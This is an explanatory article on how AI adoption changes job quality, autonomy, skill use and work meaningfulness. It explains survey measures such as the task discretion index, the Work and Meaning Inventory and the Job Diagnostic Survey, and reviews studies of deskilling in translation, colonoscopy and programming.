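# Measuring how AI changes the quality and meaning of work

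## What employment and wage figures leave out

Job quality is the set of features of a job that affect the worker's well-being. These include pay, security, hours, safety, how much say workers have over their work, whether the job uses their abilities, and how managers and clients treat them. Statistical offices publish frequent figures on how many people have jobs and what employers pay them, but they learn what the jobs are like only from occasional surveys, if at all. This gap matters more now that software can draft texts, code and reports, because an employer can adopt it, keep all the staff on the same salaries, and still change most of what they do in a day.

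### A translator who keeps her post

In an invented case, an insurance company in Basel employs a translator who turns German policy documents into French. The company installs a machine-translation system that writes the first draft of every document. The translator now corrects these drafts, a task the trade calls post-editing. Her job title, hours and salary stay the same.

Employment and wage statistics do not show this change. The worker is on the payroll at the same salary, and the labour force survey, which most countries use to calculate unemployment, still counts her as employed. The wage index does not move. If any figure changes, it is output per hour, which rises because she gets through more documents. Anyone who had only these figures would conclude that her situation was the same or slightly better.

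Her working day has changed a good deal, though. One change is to her autonomy, meaning her say over which tasks to do, how to do them and to what standard. She now judges whether the French sentence already on the screen will do, instead of deciding how to build it herself. In *Beyond the assembly line*, Girletti (2024) asked 85 salaried linguists at Swiss companies about translating and post-editing in the winter of 2021–22. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their agreement that they controlled the final quality of the text averaged 4.28 for translating and 3.90 for post-editing. Linguists who received a fully pre-translated text reported more control than those who saw the machine's suggestions in a separate window. An outsider would probably have guessed the reverse, which is a good reason to ask the workers.

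Skill use is how far a job draws on and develops the abilities of the person doing it. The abilities translation requires are easy to underrate. The journalist Sarah O'Connor, interviewed in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), describes Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you", so Petr has to judge how well two characters know each other and when in a series they would switch. Puns are harder still, and Petr likes them for that reason. In Girletti's survey, the statement "I make good use of my skills and knowledge" scored 4.45 for translating and 4.04 for post-editing. The difference was much larger for the statement that the task is creative, which scored 4.47 for translating and 3.22 for post-editing.

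Those linguists were working with the machine translation of five years ago. Later evidence points the same way, though much of it concerns hypothetical jobs. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Amos in which participants judged such jobs. They found the work less meaningful when AI did the creative part, largely because they expected less autonomy and less use of their skills.

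Dignity at work means being treated as a person who is owed respect, privacy and reasons, not only as a means of production. Suppose the Basel company's new system also logs how many seconds the translator spends on each sentence, and nobody has told her why. Her dignity has suffered, although her pay is the same. *Love's labour's found*, by Penet, Walker and Lambert, quotes some freelance translators in Britain who said their clients saw them as "a number/resource", and one who felt "disregarded as a person".

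That leaves purpose, the sense that one's work is useful to others or serves an end one values. The translator may have lost none of this, because French-speaking customers still need to understand their insurance and still receive the documents. Whether she still feels that their understanding depends on *her* is a separate question, and one economic model is built around it.

### Job quality, job satisfaction and meaningfulness

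People often use job quality, job satisfaction and work meaningfulness interchangeably, and a survey that mixes them up will give muddled answers. Job quality describes the job. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, divides it into seven parts: earnings, working time, prospects, skills and discretion, work intensity, social environment and physical environment. Job satisfaction describes the worker's attitude, and Girletti uses a standard definition of it, an "evaluative judgment of one's job ranging from positive to negative". Work meaningfulness is the worker's more specific judgement that the job as a whole is significant and worthwhile. Task meaningfulness is the same judgement about one activity. Our translator could find her job worthwhile but Tuesday's post-editing pointless.

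People can be satisfied with a job they don't find very meaningful. A compliance officer with a good salary, short hours and pleasant colleagues may well rate their job satisfaction 4 out of 5, but may rate how much the work matters 1 out of 5 because nobody opens the quarterly report they write. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) cites a finding that almost 40% of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

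Freelance translators are the opposite case. Penet and colleagues analysed survey answers collected in October 2023 from 216 members of two UK professional bodies. Adjusted to full-time hours, the translators' median profit was £28,125 a year, less than the £29,500 median salary of British workers without a degree, even though 93% of the translators had one. More than half were dissatisfied with their income, and 72% said that working conditions had got worse, but most still called the work fulfilling. Translators who had left the profession were unlikely to still be paying membership fees, so the survey probably overstates how fulfilling the work is to everyone who has tried it.

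The labour economist David Spencer, on whom Penet and colleagues draw, has a more basic objection to satisfaction scores. If work counts only as a source of good or bad feelings, Spencer writes, "we may as well be talking about a drug as talking about work". A worker can get used to a narrow job and report being content with it, so satisfaction scores can stay steady even when workers lose autonomy. The scores are still useful, but researchers also need to ask about the features of the job.

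### Why wages might reveal the loss, and when they do not

An economist could reply that wages already contain this information, so no survey is needed. The theory of compensating differentials, which goes back to Adam Smith, holds that if two jobs need the same abilities and one is cold, dangerous or dull, nobody will take the worse one at equal pay, so its employer has to offer more. The pay gap then measures how much workers dislike the difference. In the Basel case, the theory implies that if post-editing is worse than translating, the insurer must raise the translator's salary or lose her to a firm where she can still translate.

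The theory fits the way economists usually treat work. Susskind explains that in the textbook model, effort is a cost to the worker and the wage makes up for it. Economists have mostly left meaning out. The theory also has some support. Susskind cites studies in which people work harder or for less pay when they believe in an organisation's mission, and Nikolova and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes accept lower pay for a task they think significant.

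But the translator's pay rises only if several conditions hold. She must notice the change and dislike it. Another employer must still offer the old kind of work, and moving there must not be too difficult or expensive. Her pay must be open to renegotiation, which a collective agreement or a fixed salary scale can prevent for years. Other things must also stay equal, which is the hardest condition to meet with AI. When every employer in an occupation adopts the same software, she can no longer threaten to leave for a better job. Demand for her labour may fall at the same time, in which case her pay and conditions get worse together.

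That seems to be what happened to the British freelancers. They reported worse conditions and downward pressure on their rates, whereas the theory alone would imply rising rates. Before the decline, one could have concluded that they gladly accepted low pay for work they loved, and a few said that enjoying the work mattered more to them than income. However, 82% also said that they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates. Wage data can't show whether their pay was low because they enjoyed the work or because they lacked bargaining power.

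Payroll records can mislead even about hours worked. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, considers workers who give unpaid time to the parts of their job they enjoy, as a translator might spend an evening on a pun. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop people from spending longer on the pleasant ones. Two jobs with identical payroll records can therefore differ in how long people work and how they divide that time among tasks. The employer also has a reason to automate the enjoyable task, to keep staff from spending extra time on it. A salary set for the whole mix of tasks removes this distortion.

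### Gans's model of the replaceable worker

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, went further in a second theoretical paper of the same year, *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), where he asks whether a machine can reduce the meaning of work before it replaces anyone. Workers in the model value producing something useful, which is purpose in the sense used above. They also value the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task doesn't affect the first source of meaning but weakens the second, even if nobody ever switches the machine on.

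Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the translator could earn 110 a day in another job that means nothing to her. Translating is worth 10 a day to her on top of her pay: 2 because the documents are useful and 8 because their quality depends on her. She will translate for 100. Then a machine becomes available that could do the work equally well for 120 a day. No sensible employer would buy it, but because she knows it exists, the value she places on the quality depending on her falls from 8 to 2. Translating is now worth only 4 a day to her beyond the pay, so she needs 106 to stay.

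Who bears the loss depends on how pay is set. If wages adjust fully, the employer pays her 106, and the same job costs more to fill. If an old contract already pays her 108, she stays without a rise because 108 plus 4 is still more than 110. She bears the whole loss of 6 and the payroll does not change, as in the Basel case. If the contract pays 103, she was getting 3 more than the minimum she needed, a surplus economists call rent. This absorbs half the loss, and the employer must find another 3 or lose her.

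If the machine is cheaper, at 104 a day, it still costs more than the translator did at 100, so on the old terms the firm would keep her. But if wages adjust and she costs 106, the firm replaces her, although the machine does the job no better. The developer can charge a licence fee of up to 2 a day on top of the running cost. At the maximum fee, the firm's costs rise from 100 to 106, the developer gains 2, and the translator, in her other job, is as well off as before, which leaves a net loss of 4 a day. In Gans's model, an invention can therefore be profitable while making people worse off overall, because part of the developer's return comes from the meaning that the invention destroyed. For the same reason, developers may have an incentive to target a meaningful task with low pay before a dull one with high pay.

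In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Gans emphasizes publicity. A developer may profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative. Translators at firms that never buy the software also hear about it, and their loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. Gans also separates a machine's quality, which improves what it produces, from its prominence, which on its own only weakens human work.

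All of this is theory, and the premise is open to doubt. Staff translators always knew that a colleague could do their job, and it is not obvious why a capable machine should hurt more than a capable colleague. Researchers could test the premise by telling a random half of a group of translators about a system that matches their ability, leaving everyone's work unchanged, and asking both halves how much their contribution matters. They could also survey workers at firms that do not own the software before and after a well-publicised demonstration of it, and check whether those firms then had to pay more to fill the same posts. The claim about overall welfare is much harder to test, because it requires putting a money value on the lost meaning.

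Nikolova and colleagues have come close to the first of these tests. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the survey randomly credited them to either a human professional or an AI system. The AI label lowered the meaning participants found in the task by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made them 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own, mostly because of the Dutch participants. This supports the idea that a machine's involvement can make unchanged work feel less meaningful. The experiment is not a close test of Gans's mechanism, though, because participants spent only a few minutes judging finished slogans and their living did not depend on it. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that the effect may also be small because AI played little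 part in most people's work at the time.

### Reading an effect size

Surveys of work use different scales, and a half-point drop is a bigger change on a five-point scale than on a scale of 0 to 100. To compare results across surveys, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's answers vary. The result is called an effect size, and 0.07 SD is a small one.

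Among Girletti's linguists, for example, agreement with "I enjoy this task" averaged 4.36 for translating and 3.59 for post-editing. The standard deviations were 0.83 and 0.98, or about 0.9 taken together, so the 0.77-point gap is an effect size of roughly 0.85 SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average rating for post-editing would be lower than about 80% of the ratings for translating. The same calculation gives about 0.45 SD for control over quality and for the use of skills, and about 1.5 SD for creativity. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

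With the same standard deviation of 0.9, an effect of 0.07 SD is a shift of about 0.06 points. This is equivalent to one person in sixteen moving down one step on the scale while everyone else answers as before. A shift this small is hardly noticeable for one worker, but it could add up across a whole workforce.

An effect size divides the gap between average ratings by their standard deviation (SD), so it depends on how much people's answers vary. If Girletti's 0.77-point gap had come from a group whose answers differed more, with an SD of 1.5, the effect size would have been 0.51, even though the linguists would have disliked post-editing just as much. A study of one close-knit profession can therefore report a bigger effect than a national survey that found the same gap in points, so it helps to look up the raw averages and the scale before comparing the two.

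## Measuring autonomy and skill use

Researchers in Britain have asked employees the same four questions about autonomy since 1992. The questions are part of the Skills and Employment Survey, for which interviewers visit a random sample of workers at home every few years. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports the 2024 results.

### The task discretion index

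The four questions concern a worker's personal influence over how hard to work, which tasks to do, how to do them and what quality standard to meet. The possible answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not much at all", which score 3, 2, 1 and 0. The task discretion index is the average of the four scores. (Gallie and colleagues number the answers from 1 to 4, so their averages are one point higher.)

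Suppose a woman answers IT support requests at a university. She picks requests from a shared list and writes the replies in her own way. Then the university installs software that assigns each request to a member of staff and uses AI to draft the reply.

| Her influence over | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How hard she works | 3 | 2 |
| Which tasks she does | 2 | 1 |
| How she does them | 3 | 1 |
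| The quality standard | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The separate answers are more useful than the average here because they suggest what went wrong. The next request now arrives as soon as she closes the last one, which explains the lower scores for effort and choice of tasks. The drafts explain the two-point drop for method. To restore some of her autonomy, the university could make the drafts optional, which would help with method, or bring back the shared list, which would help with effort and choice of tasks.

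Gallie and colleagues round each person's average to the nearest answer and report the share of employees whose rounded average is "a great deal". If halves round up, this requires an average of at least 2.5, so the support worker just qualified before the software arrived and no longer does. A colleague whose average fell from 2.25 to 0.5 lost more autonomy than she did, but his loss would not change the share because he was already below 2.5. A study of AI should therefore report the averages and the four separate answers as well as the share.

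Autonomy in Britain has fallen by this measure. The share of employees with high task discretion dropped from 62% in 1992 to 34% in 2024, according to IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement. It fell steeply until 2001, held fairly steady until 2012, when it was 44%, and then fell again. The latest decline was sharpest among women and in care, sales and associate professional jobs. The 2024 sample has some weaknesses, since the team interviewed 2,824 people, only 32% of those it selected.

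Generative AI can't have caused most of this decline, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Older automation may have contributed, since researchers have linked industrial robots to lower autonomy in Europe. Tighter management may have too, and the index doesn't separate these causes. The national share of workers with high discretion fell by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2024. If a company adopted AI in 2022 and its own share was 3 points lower four years later, the drop would be no larger than the trend alone would predict.

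The index seems to measure something workers care about. In 2024, 64% of employees with high discretion were completely or very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46% of other employees. High discretion is more common in skilled jobs, though, so discretion probably accounts for only part of the gap.

### Control over method, hours and AI

None of the four questions is about working hours. A nurse may decide how to calm a frightened patient but have no say over when his shift starts, while a call-centre worker may choose her own hours but have to read from a script. The Job Diagnostic Survey, an American questionnaire from the 1970s, combines freedom over scheduling and procedures into one autonomy score, so these two workers could get the same score. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* separates the two, with one dimension for working time quality and another for skills and discretion.

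AI can push workers' control over their hours and their control over the content of their work in opposite directions, so it matters to measure the two separately. If software drafts replies overnight, a university may let a support worker start at ten instead of eight, while she has less say over what the replies contain. A single score covering both kinds of control could show no change.

The index also has no question about workers' control over AI. One worker opens an AI program because she finds it useful, and another has to accept or reject its draft before he can close a request. Both would appear in a survey as AI users. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe how more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. They found that workers often have considerable say over how they use it. They also write that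 uses workers find for themselves give them more freedom than tools managers introduce, but the benefits vary so widely that companies struggle to measure them.

A survey could cover this by adding three questions in the same format, asking how much influence workers have over whether they use AI, which tasks they use it for, and whether its output stands. Researchers should report the answers separately instead of adding them to the index, because a seven-question average is not comparable with thirty years of four-question averages. The last question needs careful wording, because a worker who may reject a draft but must give a reason each time has less influence than he might at first report.

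### Asking workers about their skills

Skill use is harder to measure than autonomy, because people can lose an ability without noticing. Researchers can ask workers about their skills, study records of their work, or test what they can do without AI.

The British survey includes several questions of the first kind. *Are Skill Requirements on the Rise*, a report on the 2024 wave, finds that just over a third of workers have higher qualifications than their job now requires, compared with 39% in 2006. Almost eight in ten had some job-related training in the previous year, and a similar share regard computing skills as essential or very important to their work. These questions are good at identifying people whose jobs waste their abilities, but less good at detecting fading abilities. If a firm sends everyone on a half-day course about its new chatbot, the training figure rises even if workers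 are losing the skills that the chatbot replaces.

In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) designed a more specific instrument and gave it to 403 professional writers in the United States. It lists 21 skills, such as developing a character's voice and persuading clients: five cognitive, six creative, five social and five tacit (know-how that is hard to put into words). Writers rated on a seven-point scale how their effort to develop each skill had changed since generative AI appeared.

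The scale measures effort because Varanasi and colleagues doubted that people could report their own loss of skill. Professionals may not notice the loss, especially if AI helps them keep producing good work, and may not want to admit it if they do. Practice is easier to report, and it slows the loss.

The 21 answers are very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1), and a statistical analysis supported the division into four groups of skills. These results show that the items belong together, but they don't show that the items measure skill. The average answer was 4.59, so if 4 means no change, the typical writer claimed to be putting in slightly more effort than before AI. Social skills had the lowest average, 4.31. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity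 and satisfaction.

Varanasi and colleagues write that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", which goes further than their data. They surveyed the writers once and did not test them. A writer might put less effort into a skill because AI has taken it over, or because she has mastered it. Respondents also had to remember how hard they worked at a skill several years ago. The scale would be more convincing if researchers used it twice, a year apart, and gave some of the writers a supervised writing task each time.

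### What usage records leave out

Records do not depend on anyone's memory. The university's support system can log how many AI drafts the worker sends unchanged, and AI companies can collect similar records on a far larger scale. The Anthropic Economic Index, built from more than four million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, classes roughly 57% of use as augmentation, in which the person and AI work together, and 43% as automation, in which the person hands over the task.

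Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that records like these capture how people use the abilities they already have, but not whether they are gaining or losing any. Fan gives the example of an online learning platform, with 3.2 million recorded interactions, where students spent less time on AI-solvable problems after ChatGPT came out. Their scores rose when they were unsupervised and fell when they were supervised, so anyone with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were learning more.

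### Testing people without AI

The most direct way to find out whether people have kept a skill is to test them without AI. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

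Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI colonoscopy software at the end of 2021. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of these examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

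There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the examinations took. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

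Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated and less focused when working without it. A test of unaided performance can't distinguish lost ability from lost attention, though the effect on the patient is the same either way.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 examinations, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved in their unaided examinations too, while those with lower detection rates neither improved nor got worse. The team included developers of the software, and the study did not look at beginners. Sánchez's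 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), relies only on the Polish result for evidence of lost unaided skill. It treats such before-and-after evidence as a signal to investigate, not as a demonstrated effect.

Beginners may never develop a skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling and distinguishes it from deskilling, the erosion of an ability someone already has. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for never-skilling among 52 programmers. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write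 the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, an effect size of 0.74 SD. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.) The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI ran into and fixed more errors. The AI group also rated their own learning lower, which suggests that self-reports are somewhat informative.

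Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. A usage log that recorded only who wrote the code would put all six in the same category. Seven participants who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are small, and the participants chose their own approach, so people who learn well anyway may have asked better questions.

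In the experiment's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and after stricter instructions about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another platform and check screen recordings. An employer who tests staff online should expect the same problem. The last pilot, with only 20 people, found an effect of 1.7 SD, more than twice that of the main study, so a large effect from a small group deserves suspicion.

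The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Coding assistants have also changed since GPT-4o, and agents that write and run code with little prompting leave people less to think about. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning more.

Other trials have found both losses and gains. Among those that Fan reviews, Liu and colleagues (1,222 participants) found that AI use lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. But in a trial of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among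 participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants did better on the tasks than the control group, but there was no evidence that they answered technical questions any better or worse once ChatGPT was gone. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a workplace field study, which suggests that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

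How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it, but in most of these trials the participants chose how to use it. Bastani and colleagues assigned the type of use at random in an experiment with about a thousand high-school students, which both Fan and Tsipursky describe. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse on a later exam than students without AI, while those whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not do detectably worse. Fan wants the same approach used at a much larger scale, with usage records from consenting participants, unaided tests before and after, a delay before the second test, and some unfamiliar kinds of problems. Nobody has yet done this for a large group of workers in their own jobs.

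### Tedious review and skilled troubleshooting

Armstrong and Shah found that workers at the companies they studied were shifting from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff who used to talk to customers now oversee a bot's conversations. *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports a similar shift among 319 knowledge workers surveyed by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft. Respondents who trusted the AI more said they thought less critically about its output.

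The "human in the loop" role covers jobs of very different quality. Armstrong and Shah point out that nuclear power operators and factory machine operators both supervise machines, but the nuclear operators have well-paid, interesting work, while the factory operators often earn less and their jobs are harder to fill. Generative AI is producing the same range, from people who read through its output all day to people who interpret it and work out what went wrong. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills jobs require, and they attribute much of the variation to choices by employers and software designers. Because they relied on interviews at large companies, they can describe the range but can't estimate how many jobs are at each end.

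A survey with the right questions could fill that gap. Two employees at an insurer might both be officially "in the loop". One compares AI summaries of claim letters with the originals, two hundred a day, and clicks to approve them. The other receives the claims that the AI could not settle, phones the customers and finds out what happened. The software sends both of them their cases, so both would report little influence over which tasks they do. Questions about their influence over *how* they do those tasks would distinguish the two jobs, as would questions about whether the tasks are repetitive, whether they follow a fixed procedure and whether the job requires learning new things.

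Surveys already include some of these questions. A special module on job skills in the 2022 EU Labour Force Survey covered influence over tasks, repetition and standardisation, and SOLAS, Ireland's agency for further education and training, has used the data to study all three together. Eurofound's skills and discretion index also draws on similar questions.

It is better to ask individual workers such questions than to infer the answers from job titles. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the same business problem. The researchers identified three ways of being "in the loop", which had different consequences for performance and learning. The answers may also change from year to year. As the software improves, the insurer's reviewer will find fewer mistakes, and his job may get duller even though its description stays the same.

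### When the lost skill is obsolete

Losing a skill that nobody needs may do no harm. Accounting software took over much of accountants' arithmetic, and few people would test them on long division today. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, argues that deskilling is not always bad and uses "unlearning" for deskilling that people choose because a skill no longer has any value to them.

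*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. If the device is always on and patients are better off, it is not obvious why doctors' performance without it should matter.

One reply is that AI does not always make up for the skill it displaces. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' 28.4% before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, and it has the same possible explanations as the drop in unaided detection. Another reply is that someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and one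 in which training in using AI did not protect them from bad advice.

The second reply depends on people's ability to catch errors that the AI would miss, which may shrink as AI gets better at checking its own work. Researchers could test this ability by giving workers AI output that contains a few deliberate mistakes and comparing how many they find before and after a year of using the system. If the number doesn't fall, the skills they lost were not the ones that supervision requires. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, because AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors, and tested whether people could understand code and find faults in it.

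A skill the employer no longer needs may still matter to the worker, who may need it to get a job at a firm without the same software or may enjoy using it. Belshaw thinks the important question is who decides that a skill has lost its value. Many workers would like a say. In an American survey that Lenharo (2026) cites in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The Basel translator might be happy to stop looking up insurance terms but still want to write her own sentences. If surveys asked workers which skills they would give up and which they want to keep, researchers could distinguish the losses workers chose from those their employers chose for them.

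## Measuring meaning and purpose

Workers can keep their autonomy and skills and still come to think their job is pointless, so researchers have to ask about meaning separately. They do not agree on what to ask. *Analyzing the impact of work meaningfulness on turnover intentions and job satisfaction* (Wandycz-Mejias, Roldán and Lopez-Cabrales, 2024) cites a count of 36 definitions of meaningfulness in the academic literature. Three questionnaires cover most of what a survey of AI's effects would need, though each has weaknesses.

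### The Work and Meaning Inventory

*Measuring Meaningful Work*, by Steger, Dik and Duffy, introduced the Work and Meaning Inventory, the scale of meaningful work that psychologists use most. The scale treats meaningful work as a subjective experience with three parts, and people rate ten statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements concern positive meaning, such as "I have found a meaningful career." Three concern making sense of oneself and the world through work, such as "My work helps me better understand myself." The other three concern the greater good, such as "I know my work makes a positive difference in the world." *Work as Meaning Inventory* (2023) reproduces all ten statements.

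One of the greater-good statements is worded negatively: "My work really makes no difference to the world." Researchers subtract the answer from 8, so a 2 becomes a 6. The negative wording helps them spot people who agree with everything.

A total score can hide changes in its parts. Suppose a grant writer at a cancer charity scores 5 on all ten statements, for a total of 50. The charity then buys an AI system that drafts applications. She wins more grants, so her three greater-good scores rise to 6, but she no longer learns much about the research she describes, so her three sense-making scores fall to 4. The total is still 50. Studies of AI that use the inventory should report its three parts separately.

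Answers to some of the statements may also change slowly. A translator can believe that translation is a meaningful career for years after her own job has got worse. She could also agree with "I have a good sense of what makes my job meaningful" because she has just lost what made it meaningful.

### Two questions in a European survey

National surveys rarely have room for ten questions on one subject. Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, wrote that no nationally representative survey had yet included the ten-question inventory. They instead used two items from Eurofound's European Working Conditions Survey, which ask whether the job gives workers the feeling of doing useful work and the feeling of work well done. They combined the two answers into an index from 0 to 100, using data on 48,420 employees in 30 countries from 2005,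 2010 and 2015.

Only about 5% of respondents disagreed with either statement, and the median score was about 90, so the index has much more room to record a loss of meaning than a gain. If AI made some jobs better and others worse by the same amount, the average could fall because many of the people whose jobs improved were already near the top of the scale.

The two items also measure different things. The Basel translator may still feel that her documents are useful but no longer feel, at the end of the day, that she has done something well. Nikolova and Cnossen found a correlation of 0.6 between the answers, which is high enough to justify combining them in an index, though the separate results are still worth publishing.

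One way to check a scale is to see whether it predicts what people do. Nikolova and Cnossen found that employees with higher scores took fewer sick days, did more training and wanted to retire later, but the links are weaker than their text suggests. Their estimate for retirement age is 0.025 years per point on the index, so ten more points go with wanting to retire three months later, not the 2.5 years they report. By the same arithmetic, ten points go with about a third of a day less sick leave a year, rather than almost a whole day.

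Britain also has recent national figures in *What Makes Work Meaningful*, a report from the 2024 Skills and Employment Survey that compares the answers of different groups of workers.

### The Job Diagnostic Survey

The Job Diagnostic Survey takes a different approach, because most of its questions about meaning concern the job and not the worker's feelings. Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, wanted to help companies find out which features of a job to change. Workers rate five features from 1 to 7:

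- Skill variety is how many different skills the job uses.
- Task identity is whether the worker completes a whole piece of work from beginning to end.
- Task significance is how much the work affects other people.
- Autonomy is freedom over scheduling and procedures.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows people whether they are doing it well.

The task identity question dates from 1974, but its wording suits AI surprisingly well. Workers say whether they do the whole job or only a small part, with the rest "finished by other people or by automatic machines".

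Hackman and Oldham combine the five ratings into a motivating potential score:

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The divisor is 3 because the first part is an average of three ratings. Anyone copying the formula from a later publication should check the divisor, since dividing by 2 would raise every score by 50%.

Suppose the IT support staff at the university from the previous section fill in the questionnaire before and after the new software arrives. Besides assigning requests and drafting replies, the software lets the staff help more students and shows them at once whether a reply solved the problem. Their average ratings are:

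| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 4 |
| Task identity | 5 | 3 |
| Task significance | 4 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | 4 | 5 |
| Motivating potential score | 100 | 60 |

The score is (6 + 5 + 4)/3 × 5 × 4 = 100 before and (4 + 3 + 5)/3 × 3 × 5 = 60 after. Scores on the original seven-point scale range from 1 to 343, and the average in Hackman and Oldham's data was about 125. An engineering maintenance job scored 260, and a job processing cheques in the back room of a bank scored 30. Some versions, such as the one in *Motivational Principles as Applied to Supervision*, use a five-point scale with a maximum score of 125, so a score of 100 is below average on the original scale but close to the top on this one.

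The 40% fall in the score reflects more than a loss of meaning. In Hackman and Oldham's theory, only the first three features make work feel meaningful, and their average fell only from 5 to 4. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback tells them what the results are. If the university restored the staff's autonomy to 5 and changed nothing else, the score would return to 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, although the work would still use fewer skills than before.

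### Problems with multiplying ratings

Hackman and Oldham multiply a job's average rating on the meaning features by its ratings for autonomy and feedback, because they think a job motivates people only if it offers meaning, responsibility and knowledge of results together. But multiplication needs a scale with a true zero, such as weight or income, and ratings have none. Suppose job A averages 2 on the meaning features and 6 on both autonomy and feedback, while job B gets 4 on everything. Job A scores 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 and job B scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the questionnaire had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the order would reverse, with job A scoring 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 and job B scoring 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

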